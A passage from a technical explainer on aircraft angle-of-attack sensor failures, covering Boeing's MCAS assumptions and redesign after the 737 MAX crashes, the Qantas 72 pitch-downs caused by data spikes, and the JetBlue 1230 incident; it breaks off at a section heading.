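The recorded data fit the American explanation better. Just after takeoff, the vane's readings jumped by almost 40° in under a second. A vane that has lost its blade can swing freely, which could explain the jump. A failed heater does not readily explain it, because ice takes time to build up and tends to leave the vane stuck. The anti-ice warning in the cockpit is consistent with a heater fault, but it came on four seconds after the readings began to diverge, and losing the blade would also trigger it because the heating element is inside the blade.

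Whether an electrical defect or a bird strike caused the sensor fault matters for prevention, because a defect from the factory could affect other aircraft of the same type, and a bird strike can happen to any of them. The cause makes no difference to how MCAS responded, because in either case the software received a high angle of attack marked as valid, as it had from a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air 610.

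The second disagreement is about the pilots. The NTSB complained that the report gave too little attention to human performance. The BEA held that the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated. The recordings contain a good deal of evidence for this. While the stick shaker was active, the captain repeatedly tried to engage an autopilot that relied on the faulty data, and then had the flaps retracted, which allowed MCAS to activate. The crew left the thrust near its takeoff setting and let the aircraft exceed its speed limit. They used the cutout switches before the aircraft was back in trim, and when they restored power to the motor, they did not hold the trim switch long enough.

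An investigation meant to prevent the next accident needs to explain the crew's actions, and naming MCAS as the cause does not explain them. The American and French criticism is fair to that extent, but the crew's actions do not replace MCAS as the cause. The pilots found the right switches within 38 seconds while dealing with several warnings, most of them false. Their mistakes were in the order and speed of the steps. To survive, they had to restore the trim fully with the electric switches, cut off the motor within five seconds of letting go, and keep the aircraft slow enough for the hand wheels to work. Because one vane had failed, they had to do this shortly after takeoff, against software they knew only from a bulletin. The certification rule that no single failure may be catastrophic exists so that a flight does not depend on a crew managing these steps under such conditions.

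## What Boeing had assumed about MCAS, and how the MAX was changed

The rule against catastrophic single failures did not prevent MCAS from relying on one vane, because Boeing's safety assessment had rated a false activation two categories below catastrophic. That rating was based on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Most of these assumptions followed FAA guidance, but the accident flights contradicted them. The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues and required Boeing to correct them before the MAX could carry passengers again.

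### A hazard rated "major"

A failure's severity rating determines how closely the manufacturer has to analyze it and how rare it has to be. According to KNKT, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope. It reasoned that a pilot could hold the nose up with the elevators alone and then use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column. It considered the cutout switches available but not required.

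The major rating let Boeing skip two studies that are required for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other starts with a dangerous outcome and looks for its possible causes. KNKT believes the first would have exposed MCAS's dependence on a single vane.

The rating also made a single vane look reliable enough. In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing had recorded 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to angle-of-attack faults, or about one in ten million hours. That is a hundredth of the limit for a major failure, which is one in 100,000 hours. The same rate would have been borderline for a hazardous failure. If the failure had been rated catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one vane, whatever its failure rate. KNKT estimates a higher rate for the MAX,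 one failure per million sensor hours, but bases this on a single event.

Boeing first rated the hazard when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6°, and it is unclear how thoroughly the company tested the later limit of 2.5°. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated a false activation of 0.6° but not one of 2.5°. But according to a footnote in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the 2016 change and kept the same rating. Both statements can be true if the later sessions did not include a full false activation at low speed, but neither report settles this. Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the wider use of MCAS but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the higher limit.

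### Three seconds to react

Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The two Lion Air captains did respond in that time, but they responded to the heavy column by pulling it back, which did not stop MCAS. The captain of flight 610 pulled less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, and the captain of flight 043 took two to three seconds. The captain of flight 610 did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for 10 seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer by the full 2.5°. According to the NTSB timeline, the captain of Ethiopian 302 first used trim about 12 seconds after MCAS started.

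In the FAA's guidance on autopilot failures, the three-second figure is the shortest time a test pilot should wait, in climb or cruise, between recognizing a failure and starting to recover. It is not a measurement of how airline pilots behave, and a crew that has to work out which of several warnings matters may need much longer.

Boeing's simulator tests left out those other warnings. To reproduce a false activation, Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, without simulating the cause. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. A real vane failure also set off the stick shaker and produced disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes before MCAS moved the stabilizer. The accident crews therefore had several problems to diagnose instead of one, and the first pointed to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.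 The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response.

This criticism also applies to the FAA, because Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models and they were consistent with the agency's rules. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely people are to make errors in operating a given design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing such assumptions and that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

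For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the pilots complete a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The pilots must therefore be able to control the aircraft with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. The new software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabilizer moves too far from that position, the software disables MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System for the remainder of the flight.

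Boeing also tested the new design with airline pilots. Four crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios in a simulator. The scenarios included a vane that read 40° too high and a vane that broke off during takeoff. Four crews are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but these tests at least began with a sensor failure rather than with the stabilizer moving.

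### Repeated activations

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated falsely several times in a row. They judged this no worse than a single false activation because they assumed the pilot would trim out each one completely. That corresponds to r = 1 in the previous section's formula, the only case in which the error does not accumulate. The "major" rating therefore depended on pilots correcting fully every time, an assumption Boeing did not test in its hazard assessment.

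The new software allows one activation for each period of high angle of attack. The trim switches still interrupt MCAS, but releasing them no longer resets it. If the angle is still high and increasing, MCAS can continue, but only up to the original limit for that activation. For example, if the limit is 2.5° and MCAS has moved the stabilizer 1.5° when the pilot starts to trim, it can later add at most 1°. MCAS can activate again only after the measured angle has dropped well below the threshold. A faulty vane could still start several activations by swinging up and down, and the limit on total stabilizer movement guards against that.

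Another, less discussed change to the activation logic would probably have mattered more on the accident flights. MCAS now activates only if, after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the measured angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it. On Ethiopian 302, the left vane was already reading 74.5° before the crew retracted the flaps. On Lion Air 610, the left reading was about 21° too high from the start. A vane stuck on a high value throughout the climb never produces the required rise, so this condition alone would have kept MCAS inactive on the Ethiopian flight and probably prevented its first activation on the Lion Air flight.

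### What the crews knew

In discussions that began in March 2016, the month it raised the stabilizer limit, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from the 737 NG. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered a malfunction. The FAA agreed, but the meeting minutes do not record the reasoning. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA did not consider a failure like the one on Lion Air 610 during these discussions.

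There is a reasonable argument for keeping manuals short, and the certification rules exclude information unrelated to airworthiness or about things the crew cannot control. But Boeing was also relying on the crew to stop a malfunctioning MCAS. Pilots moving to the MAX did not practice the runaway stabilizer procedure again, and nothing in the cockpit linked the intermittent trim movements to that procedure.

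The FAA made a similar misjudgment after the Lion Air crash. It concluded from the data for flight 043 that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. This was a lot to infer from one crew that had needed 12 activations and had a third pilot in the cockpit, especially since the next crew to face the failure had died. On November 7, 2018, the agency ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabilizer procedure as an interim measure. The MAX kept flying with the original software for another four months.

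The AOA DISAGREE alert, which was missing from most of the fleet, would have given crews and mechanics a better starting point for finding the fault. Boeing had included the alert in the system description that the FAA used to certify the aircraft, but neither noticed before the MAX entered service that the software did not match the description. KNKT partly attributes the failed maintenance after flight 043 to the missing alert, because the engineer had only the disagreeing speeds and altitudes to work from. The alert now works on every MAX and stays on below 400 feet, where the old software allowed it to disappear.

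Boeing added or revised eight checklists. The runaway stabilizer checklist now also covers trim movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, even if it is not continuous. Pilots have to memorize the steps for controlling airspeed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column, both of which would have helped on Ethiopian 302. The checklist also includes a note that the hand wheels are easier to turn at lower speed.

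The FAA first evaluated an early version of the new software and concluded that ground training would be enough. MCAS had been meant to make simulator training unnecessary, but that training became mandatory after the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities carried out a joint evaluation in September 2020. Pilots practice an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that they have to trim by hand, and a takeoff with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading.

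### Two vanes without a tiebreaker

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the interim order of 2018. It mainly required new flight control software, in which each of the two computers compares the readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software disables MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight. The pilots see a SPEED TRIM FAIL light but don't need to act on it.

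Readings from healthy vanes also differ at times, because the vanes are on opposite sides of the nose, where the air can meet them at slightly different angles, and each has its own mechanical and electrical tolerances. A much lower threshold would disable MCAS on aircraft with no fault. The AOA DISAGREE alert appears only when the difference is more than 10°, so a 7° difference disables MCAS without triggering the alert.

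Suppose the left vane reads 24° and the right vane 3°. The 21° difference doesn't show which vane is wrong. Using the higher reading would risk a false intervention, and using the lower one would risk a missed intervention. With three vanes, the computer could use the two that agree, but the 737 has only two. The remaining option is to stop using both readings and switch off the function that needs them.

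MCAS can switch off when its sensors disagree because the aircraft remains safe to fly without it. The FAA's test pilots confirmed that the MAX can fly and land safely after a complete failure of MCAS and that its basic stall behavior meets the rules with or without the system. Without MCAS, the control column is lighter in maneuvers that airline flights seldom involve. If losing a function could be catastrophic, switching it off would not be an acceptable response to a disagreement, and two sensors would not be enough.

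Smaller disagreements, such as 4°, pass the comparison, so the software still has to choose a value. It takes the median of the two current readings and the value it selected last time. If the last value was 4°, the left vane reads 4° and the right vane flickers between 1° and 8°, the result stays at 4°. The FAA describes this step as a defense against small oscillations. It also means that as the angle rises, the selected value can climb only to the lower of the two readings, so a vane that reads slightly too high cannot push the selected value over the threshold unless the other vane is above it too.

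The new design still relies on a single vane in one situation. If the air data unit detects an electrical fault in one vane's circuit and marks its reading invalid, MCAS continues to use the other vane with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable and because a false activation could now happen only once. This is reasonable if airlines repair a flagged sensor promptly, but the Lion Air aircraft flew several times with a recurring fault of this kind before the engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor. On each such flight, the other vane could also fail.

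The sensor's manufacturer also added an independent final check to its repair manual to catch an offset like the one Xtra Aerospace had probably introduced. Before a grounded MAX could return to service, its operator had to test both vanes with a fixture that holds them at known angles.

The two flight control computers now also check each other. While reviewing the trim system, Boeing and the FAA had found a very rare fault inside a computer that could make the stabilizer run away and required a timely response from the pilots. Each computer now calculates the trim command and compares it with the commands both computers are sending. If one computer's commands are wrong for a total of one second, the other blocks them and takes over the trim. Both computers use the same input data for this comparison, so it can catch a faulty processor but not a faulty vane, which has to be caught by comparing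 the vanes' readings.

### The stick shaker that pilots could not turn off

The 2020 software stopped a false reading from moving the stabilizer, but the same reading could still set off the stick shaker and distort the captain's airspeed and altitude. Several foreign authorities suggested that pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in simulators with six pilots and 42 test cases. The pilots eventually found and pulled the breaker, but they could not do so with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and the task took too much attention from their main duties. One of them had to leave the seat. In one case, pulling a neighboring breaker silenced the shaker but caused other problems that the crew did not detect.

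The FAA rejected the idea. It rated a false stick shaker as major, which meant that the crew could still fly safely and did not need a way to turn it off. Boeing had given the same rating to a false MCAS activation, but the evidence was better this time, and included simulator sessions with airline crews and the record of similar failures on the 737 NG, which has no MCAS. Canada's regulator disagreed. According to Boeing, it held that the constant noise and vibration affected the pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and it required the company to add a switch.

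### Finding the bad vane

Boeing combined this switch with a new way of checking the vanes, which it calls the enhanced angle-of-attack system and introduced on the 737-10, the longest MAX. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) uses the legal term, a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system". A synthetic angle of attack is one that a computer works out from other measurements and uses to check the vanes. In steady flight with the wings level and no vertical wind, for example, it can subtract the climb angle from the pitch:

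α ≈ θ − γ, with sin γ = vertical speed / true airspeed

An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and 250 knots has a climb angle γ of about 3.4°. If its pitch θ is 8°, its angle of attack α should be about 4.6°, and a vane that reads 25° must be wrong. A 10% error in the airspeed would change this estimate by about a third of a degree. Rising or sinking air would change it more, so the estimate is better for finding large vane errors than small ones.

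This formula illustrates the principle and is not Boeing's published method. Boeing's engineers describe five monitors, which check whether each vane behaves as it should in a particular phase of flight. As the aircraft pitches up and lifts off, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle. Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should settle near zero. The software also checks for signs of a bird strike, which can make a vane's reading jump very high and cut the current to its heater.

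These checks can identify the faulty vane because they compare each vane with its expected behavior instead of with the other vane. If only the left vane fails to settle after takeoff, it is the faulty one. The pilots then see an AOA FAIL alert that shows which side has failed, so they no longer need a long checklist to find out. The software either stops the bad reading from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. This should prevent the false stick shaker and the false airspeeds and altitudes, while the stick shaker on the other side can still warn of a real stall.

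Two of the monitors closely match the MAX accidents. The 21° offset on Lion Air 610 would have kept the left vane's reading from settling near zero. The bird-strike check is designed to detect the sudden jump and heater warning that occurred on Ethiopian 302. Boeing's engineers also searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and say the monitors would have caught every one they found. This is encouraging, but it is easier to design monitors for failures already on record than for new ones. A vane that freezes at a normal angle in cruise would be harder to catch, because it has already behaved correctly at takeoff and its reading does not jump.

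If a false reading gets past the monitors, the pilots can pull the new switch to stop the stick shaker. The system must also include a way to turn off overspeed alerts. These depend on airspeed, which a faulty vane can distort, so without a way to turn them off, a single sensor could leave the crew unable to stop a warning they know is false.

Boeing also revisited the older safety assessments. The 737-10 required 31 of them, and engineers wrote the one for the stall-warning computer from scratch, according to Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026). Engineers now have to consider how pilots will respond to a failure and to erroneous data.

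### The deadlines for the upgrade

A US law passed after the accidents ties the upgrade of the whole MAX fleet to the certification of the 737-10. The FAA certified that aircraft on October 20, 2026, which started two deadlines:

| From | Restriction |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2027 | The FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any MAX whose design lacks the upgrade |
| October 20, 2029 | No one may operate a MAX that lacks the upgrade |

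The upgrade consists of the enhanced angle-of-attack system and the means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or their equivalents. Boeing must pay for it, according to the FAA's notice to airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Older aircraft need new software and a new cockpit panel. The FAA must first approve the design changes for the other MAX models, and Boeing must then send airlines the installation instructions.

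Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported that Boeing expected to start delivering the MAX 10 within months and had 1,555 orders for it. Boeing plans to make the system standard on all new MAX aircraft and to offer it as a retrofit for those already in service. The FAA plans to enforce the retrofit on aircraft registered in the United States. Until an older MAX is retrofitted, its flight control computers can detect that the two vanes disagree, but the pilots still have to work out which one is wrong.

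## Qantas Flight 72: one faulty data unit out of three

Unlike the 737 MAX, the Airbus A330 has a third vane and air data unit, so its computers can tell which reading disagrees with the other two. On October 7, 2008, one of the three units on Qantas flight 72 sent false values, and the flight control computers twice pushed the nose down in level cruise. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. The computers filtered out nearly all of the false values, but a few got through because of the rule the computers followed just after filtering one out.

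### The flight

The aircraft was carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. At 12:40:26 local time, air data unit 1 began to produce spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Brief stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. The first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so the captain flew by those. The crew received a message about a fault in the inertial half of unit 1, but none about the air data half.

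Two minutes after the first spike, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, by which time it had lost about 150 feet. It descended 690 feet in all, over 23 seconds, before returning to its previous altitude. The vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g in the middle of the cabin and probably exceeded −1.2 g at the rear, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their belts unfastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats. Less than three minutes later, a second, weaker pitch-down took the nose to 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

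The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. Nobody died, but the ATSB counted at least 119 injured people, 12 of them seriously.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

The flight control computers did not use the vanes' readings directly. Slightly simplified from the ATSB's description, they worked as follows:

1. Read the angle of attack from each of the three units, and ignore any value that its unit has marked invalid.
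2. Compare each value with the median, the middle one of the three. If a value stays too far from the median for more than one second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. In normal operation, take the average of values 1 and 2.
4. Limit how fast this average can change.
5. If value 1 or value 2 is too far from the median, stop using the current values and hold the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
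6. When the hold ends, average the current values 1 and 2 and use the result for one sample, without repeating the check in step 5 or applying the rate limit. Then return to step 3.

Using the median alone would have made a single false value harmless, because the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°. But in a sideslip, vanes 2 and 3, both on the right side of the nose, can be wrong together. If both read 7° while vane 1, on the left, correctly reads 4°, the median is 7° and the correct value looks faulty. The average of vanes 1 and 2 is 5.5°, which is closer to the correct value.

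The drawback of an average is that half of any error gets through. The rate limit and the hold were there to keep large errors out, and they dealt with almost every kind of fault:

| Fault in unit 1 | What the computers did | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Value jumps and stays wrong | Held the last good value, rejected unit 1 after one second, then used units 2 and 3 | None |
| Value drifts away slowly | The same, once the error passed the threshold | Brief and minor |
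| One short spike | Held the last good value for 1.2 seconds | None |
| Several short spikes during one hold | Ignored all of them | None |
| A short spike, with another present 1.2 seconds after the first began | Accepted the second spike | Possible nose-down command |

### From 2.3 to 26 degrees

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in an engineering simulator. The true angle of attack was about 2.3°. A first spike started a hold at that value. When the hold ended, unit 1 was sending another spike of 50.6°, and the computers averaged it with the correct value from unit 2:

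(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°

The simulation matched the recorded elevator movement when the second spike continued for about 0.4 seconds after the hold. The whole spike must have lasted less than a second, because otherwise the computers would have rejected unit 1.

An angle-of-attack value of 26° triggered both the angle-of-attack protection, which commanded 4° of nose-down elevator, and the anti pitch-up compensation for swept wings at high speed, which commanded another 6°. The elevators moved to the combined 10° at about 15° per second.

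The rate limit normally slows a false value on its way in, but the computers skipped it for the first sample after a hold, so the angle they used jumped straight to 26°. When the spike ended, the limit applied again and prolonged the error by letting the angle fall only gradually. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on the pitch. A hard limit had overridden the pilot because of false data, in daylight and good weather, after he had correctly stopped trusting his display.

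The A330's 30° plausibility limit did not catch the false reading of 50.6°, because the computers applied the limit to the average, which was 26°, and not to each reading. With a true angle of 2.3°, a spike above about 58° would have taken the average past 30°. That would have ended normal law and removed 4° of the 10° elevator command, so a larger error would have done less harm. The ATSB lists range checks on each reading among the features that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect.

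Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. The sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, but the elevators moved only 5.4° nose-down because the computers' self-checks had by then disabled parts of the system. Comparing a computer's two channels does not reveal a steady false angle, because both calculate the same wrong elevator position. But the channels read the data at slightly different moments, so a spike made them briefly calculate different positions and register a fault. After the first pitch-down, computer 1 could no longer control the elevators or lead the others in normal law. During the second, the remaining computers also registered faults, and the aircraft dropped into alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection.

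Airbus had designed this comparison to catch faulty processors, but here it also limited how often a faulty sensor unit could trigger the full command. Some danger remained because unit 1 kept producing spikes until landing, and the anti pitch-up compensation, which also works in alternate law, was still available above Mach 0.65.

### A cure for a different problem

The first version of the A330's algorithm, copied from the A320, did not include the 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong during a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system. The computers rejected unit 1, although vane 1 was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the hold, which lets a temporary disagreement pass before the computers use new readings.

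The designers deliberately left the sample at the end of the hold unchecked. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on a remembered angle in dynamic maneuvers. If one hold could lead directly to another, the computers might keep using an old, low value while the real angle rose toward a stall. The designers therefore required a new value before another hold could begin. This reduced the risk that the protection would fail to act when needed, but it also meant that a faulty value could trigger it.

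The gap was harder to close than it looks in hindsight. The computers could have compared the new values with the median again and used the two units that agreed, but the 1991 test flight had shown that units 2 and 3 could agree and both be wrong.

### Why the safety assessment missed it

In its safety assessment for the flight control system, Airbus had foreseen that a false high angle of attack could cause a nose-down command the crew could not counteract. It rated this failure as hazardous, one category below catastrophic. The engineers looked for combinations of faults that could produce it and found only one, in which two units sent similar false values at the same time. They judged this extremely improbable. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

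They based that conclusion on what they knew about spikes. Airbus had seen angle-of-attack spikes on many flights, but very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the air data unit, had analyzed how each component could fail and what would follow, but its analysis did not include frequent spikes marked as valid. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would have seemed too unlikely to test. But a faulty unit that produces dozens of spikes is much more likely to produce two at that interval. The recorders stored more than 40 angle-of-attack spikes on this flight, even though they sampled the value only once a second and unit 1 sent it 16 times a second.

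The ATSB thinks the engineers would probably have found the weakness if they had started from the algorithm instead of from known equipment faults, and worked through every type of input in each mode of operation, especially at the transitions between modes. Such a search is impractical for a whole flight control system, but the ATSB considers it easier to justify for a small change to a safety-critical function, such as the 1991 redesign. Airbus ran simulations and tests to check that the new algorithm solved the problem from the test flight and caused none of the problems Airbus had already listed.

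An outside reviewer was unlikely to catch the error either. Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said the certifying authority had probably not discussed the change at the time, since manufacturers generally presented only the final design.

### An altitude labeled as an angle

The value of 50.6° was probably the aircraft's altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit sends each value as a string of bits, with a label that identifies the quantity. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude stands for 45° in an angle of attack, and each bit below it is worth half as much as the one above. The aircraft was flying at 37,000 feet, which is 32,768 plus 4,096 plus a small remainder. Since 4,096 is an eighth of 32,768, the bits for those two numbers, read as an angle, give 45° plus an eighth of 45°, or 50.6°.

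In 88% of the Mach number spikes, the bits exactly matched the aircraft's altitude at that moment, even as the aircraft descended. The evidence for angle of attack is weaker, because one 50.6° spike occurred after the descent had begun and many later spikes did not match the altitude. The ATSB thinks mislabeled data, such as altitude labeled as Mach number, probably caused many of the spikes, but it never found the exact mechanism.

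Northrop Grumman had estimated that the unit's built-in tests would detect 98.5% of failures in the processor module. They missed this one for several reasons:

- The unit checked whether each value was within its permitted range before it attached the label, and the mix-up came afterwards. A later check would not have helped in this case, because the permitted range for angle of attack went up to 90°.
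- The unit added a check bit that lets a receiver detect damage in transmission, but only after the mix-up. The bit was therefore correct for the wrong contents.
- Another test sent a dummy value and read it back. It tested the transmitter and not whether the real values had the right labels.

The unit also had a simple version of the synthetic angle-of-attack check that Boeing later developed for the 737. In fast, level flight, it compared the angle of attack with the pitch, because the two should be nearly equal. But the check needed inertial data from the same unit, which had already marked them as invalid. Even if the check had worked, it would only have sent a low-priority message to the maintenance system.

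The same failure also corrupted the unit's inertial data, but those errors accumulated, which made them easier to detect. The calculated groundspeed, for instance, drifted up to the limit of 1,000 knots. The tests detected errors of this size and marked the inertial data as invalid. The air data returned to normal after every spike, so the tests passed the data as valid.

### The suspected particle strike

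The ATSB could not establish what put the unit into this state. It judged that a software bug, a permanent hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference were each unlikely to be the cause. The interference it considered included transmissions from a naval communication station near Learmonth, which had attracted much public suspicion.

The investigation could not rule out a high-energy particle as the cause. These particles come mostly from cosmic radiation and are much more common at cruising altitude than on the ground. A particle that strikes a chip can change a stored bit without damaging the hardware, so the device works again after a restart, as the faulty unit did. Newer units of the same model could detect and correct single-bit memory errors, but this one could not.

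There are also reasons to doubt that a particle triggered the failure. Northrop Grumman estimated that particles would change a bit in the memory of an older unit about once every 51,000 hours. At that rate, the 128 million hours accumulated by all units of this model would have produced about 2,500 such errors, yet the spike failure is known to have occurred only three times. Two of the three cases involved the same unit, and the third involved one with a processor module from an adjacent production batch. Particles strike units at random, so if one was the trigger, these units probably also had a weakness that most others lacked. The ATSB could not practically test the affected units with particle radiation and concluded that it had too little evidence to estimate how likely this explanation was.

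### What the crew could have done

The crew could have prevented both pitch-downs by switching off the air data half of unit 1 on the overhead panel. But they had only two minutes before the first one, no message or procedure instructing them to do so, and no reason to connect the warnings with the flight controls.

The other two cases of the spike failure show how much such a cue matters. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft caused false stall and overspeed warnings for half an hour on a flight from Hong Kong to Perth. The crew eventually noticed a faint fault light and switched off the unit's air data, which stopped the warnings. The aircraft never pitched down. Mechanics tested the unit, found no fault and returned it to service.

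The third case occurred on December 27, 2008, on another Qantas A330. Eight days after the accident on flight 72, Airbus had issued a procedure for crews to switch off a unit's air data whenever its inertial part reported a fault. The crew did so 28 seconds after the failure began, and this flight had no pitch-down either.

### Redesigning the algorithm

Airbus removed the hold. The new algorithm still averages values 1 and 2, but it adds checks that the three values are consistent. It also monitors each value for oscillation and rejects the unit for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. This addresses a weakness in the old rule, which rejected a unit only if a value was wrong for a full second without interruption. A unit could therefore send false values for an hour and remain in use, as long as each error lasted less than a second.

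Qantas had an interim version of the new software on its A330s by November 2009, and in 2011 EASA certified the final versions for all but one A330 and A340 model. Airbus also examined how the computers processed the unit's other outputs and found some further weaknesses in handling repeated spikes. None were serious, and they mattered only when another unit was already out of use.

Improving the air data unit was more difficult. Northrop Grumman tried adding a check that compared the labels and values the unit sent with those expected, but this interfered with tasks that had to run many times a second. It instead made the dummy-value test more sensitive and had the affected half of the unit stop all transmissions when the test detects a serious failure. The unit still does not check every value against its label, so the flight control computers have to detect any errors it misses.

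### Hazardous or catastrophic

The ATSB agreed with Airbus that the failure was hazardous rather than catastrophic. The elevator command on flight 72 was close to the largest the two functions could give, and the aircraft lost 690 feet from 37,000 feet. Near the ground, the command would have been weaker because the anti pitch-up compensation does not work at approach speeds. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject a faulty unit before then. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

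These limits on size and duration are the main reason the flight ended with injuries and not a crash. They restricted the effect of a false reading, however it got past the voting. MCAS, by contrast, could move the stabilizer again after every partial correction by the pilot.

The evidence on frequency is weaker. One such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures, so the ATSB found the record consistent with the certification requirements. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be from about one in a billion hours to one in five million, and the upper end is above the limit. The observed rate was also 36 times Airbus's own stricter target for this failure, the 10⁻⁹ normally required for catastrophic failures.

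Because the failure was rated hazardous, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic also did not apply to it. The design could therefore comply even though one faulty unit was enough to cause the pitch-down.

### JetBlue 1230

Another Airbus pitched down in cruise on October 30, 2025, and investigators again had to consider corrupted data. JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's summary, republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the agency's records.

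The JetBlue A320's autopilot stayed engaged, unlike the autopilot on Qantas 72. According to preliminary information in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and "likely" happened while control was switching between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). An early report, AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), attributed the event to a malfunction in the second ELAC, which JetBlue had since replaced. The NTSB's summary describes the design of the ELAC software only as "a possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and does not mention radiation.

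The radiation theory comes from Airbus. In a November 28 notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, Airbus said that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. The same day, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives requiring airlines to replace L104 with L103+. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft were potentially affected. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change and described intense solar radiation as a possible cause.

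Regulators could issue the directive without proof that the vulnerability had caused the incident. They had to decide whether thousands of aircraft could safely keep flying, and a plausible risk of another pitch-down was enough to justify acting. To explain flight 1230, investigators would also have to show that radiation corrupted data in one of its ELACs and that the corrupted data moved the elevators. The investigation was still open when the NTSB published its summary. Its investigators had attended an examination of the ELACs at Thales in France, and other components had gone to their manufacturers.

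None of these accounts shows that an envelope protection was active on the JetBlue flight. A flight control computer can move the elevators for many other reasons, such as following autopilot commands. The JetBlue failure also cannot have been exactly the same as the one on Qantas 72, because the A320 processes angle of attack with a different algorithm that has no 1.2-second hold.

On Qantas 72, the false values came from a sensor unit, and a better comparison with the other two units could have stopped them. If radiation did corrupt data inside an ELAC, the error arose later, in the computer that uses the sensor data, and comparing sensors cannot catch an error there. That computer needs its own defenses, such as memory that corrects errors or a second channel that checks its commands.

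## Perpignan 2008 and Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote the correct one

Comparing three vanes exposes a faulty one only if the other two are right. On two Airbus A320-family flights, two of the three vanes froze at nearly the same angle, so the one that disagreed was the only one still working. The protection then relied on a constant reading of about 4°. On November 27, 2008, an A320 slowed until it stalled near Perpignan, in southern France, and the protection never acted. On November 5, 2014, the protection on a Lufthansa A321 pushed the nose down during a normal climb over northern Spain, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

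### One reading, two thresholds

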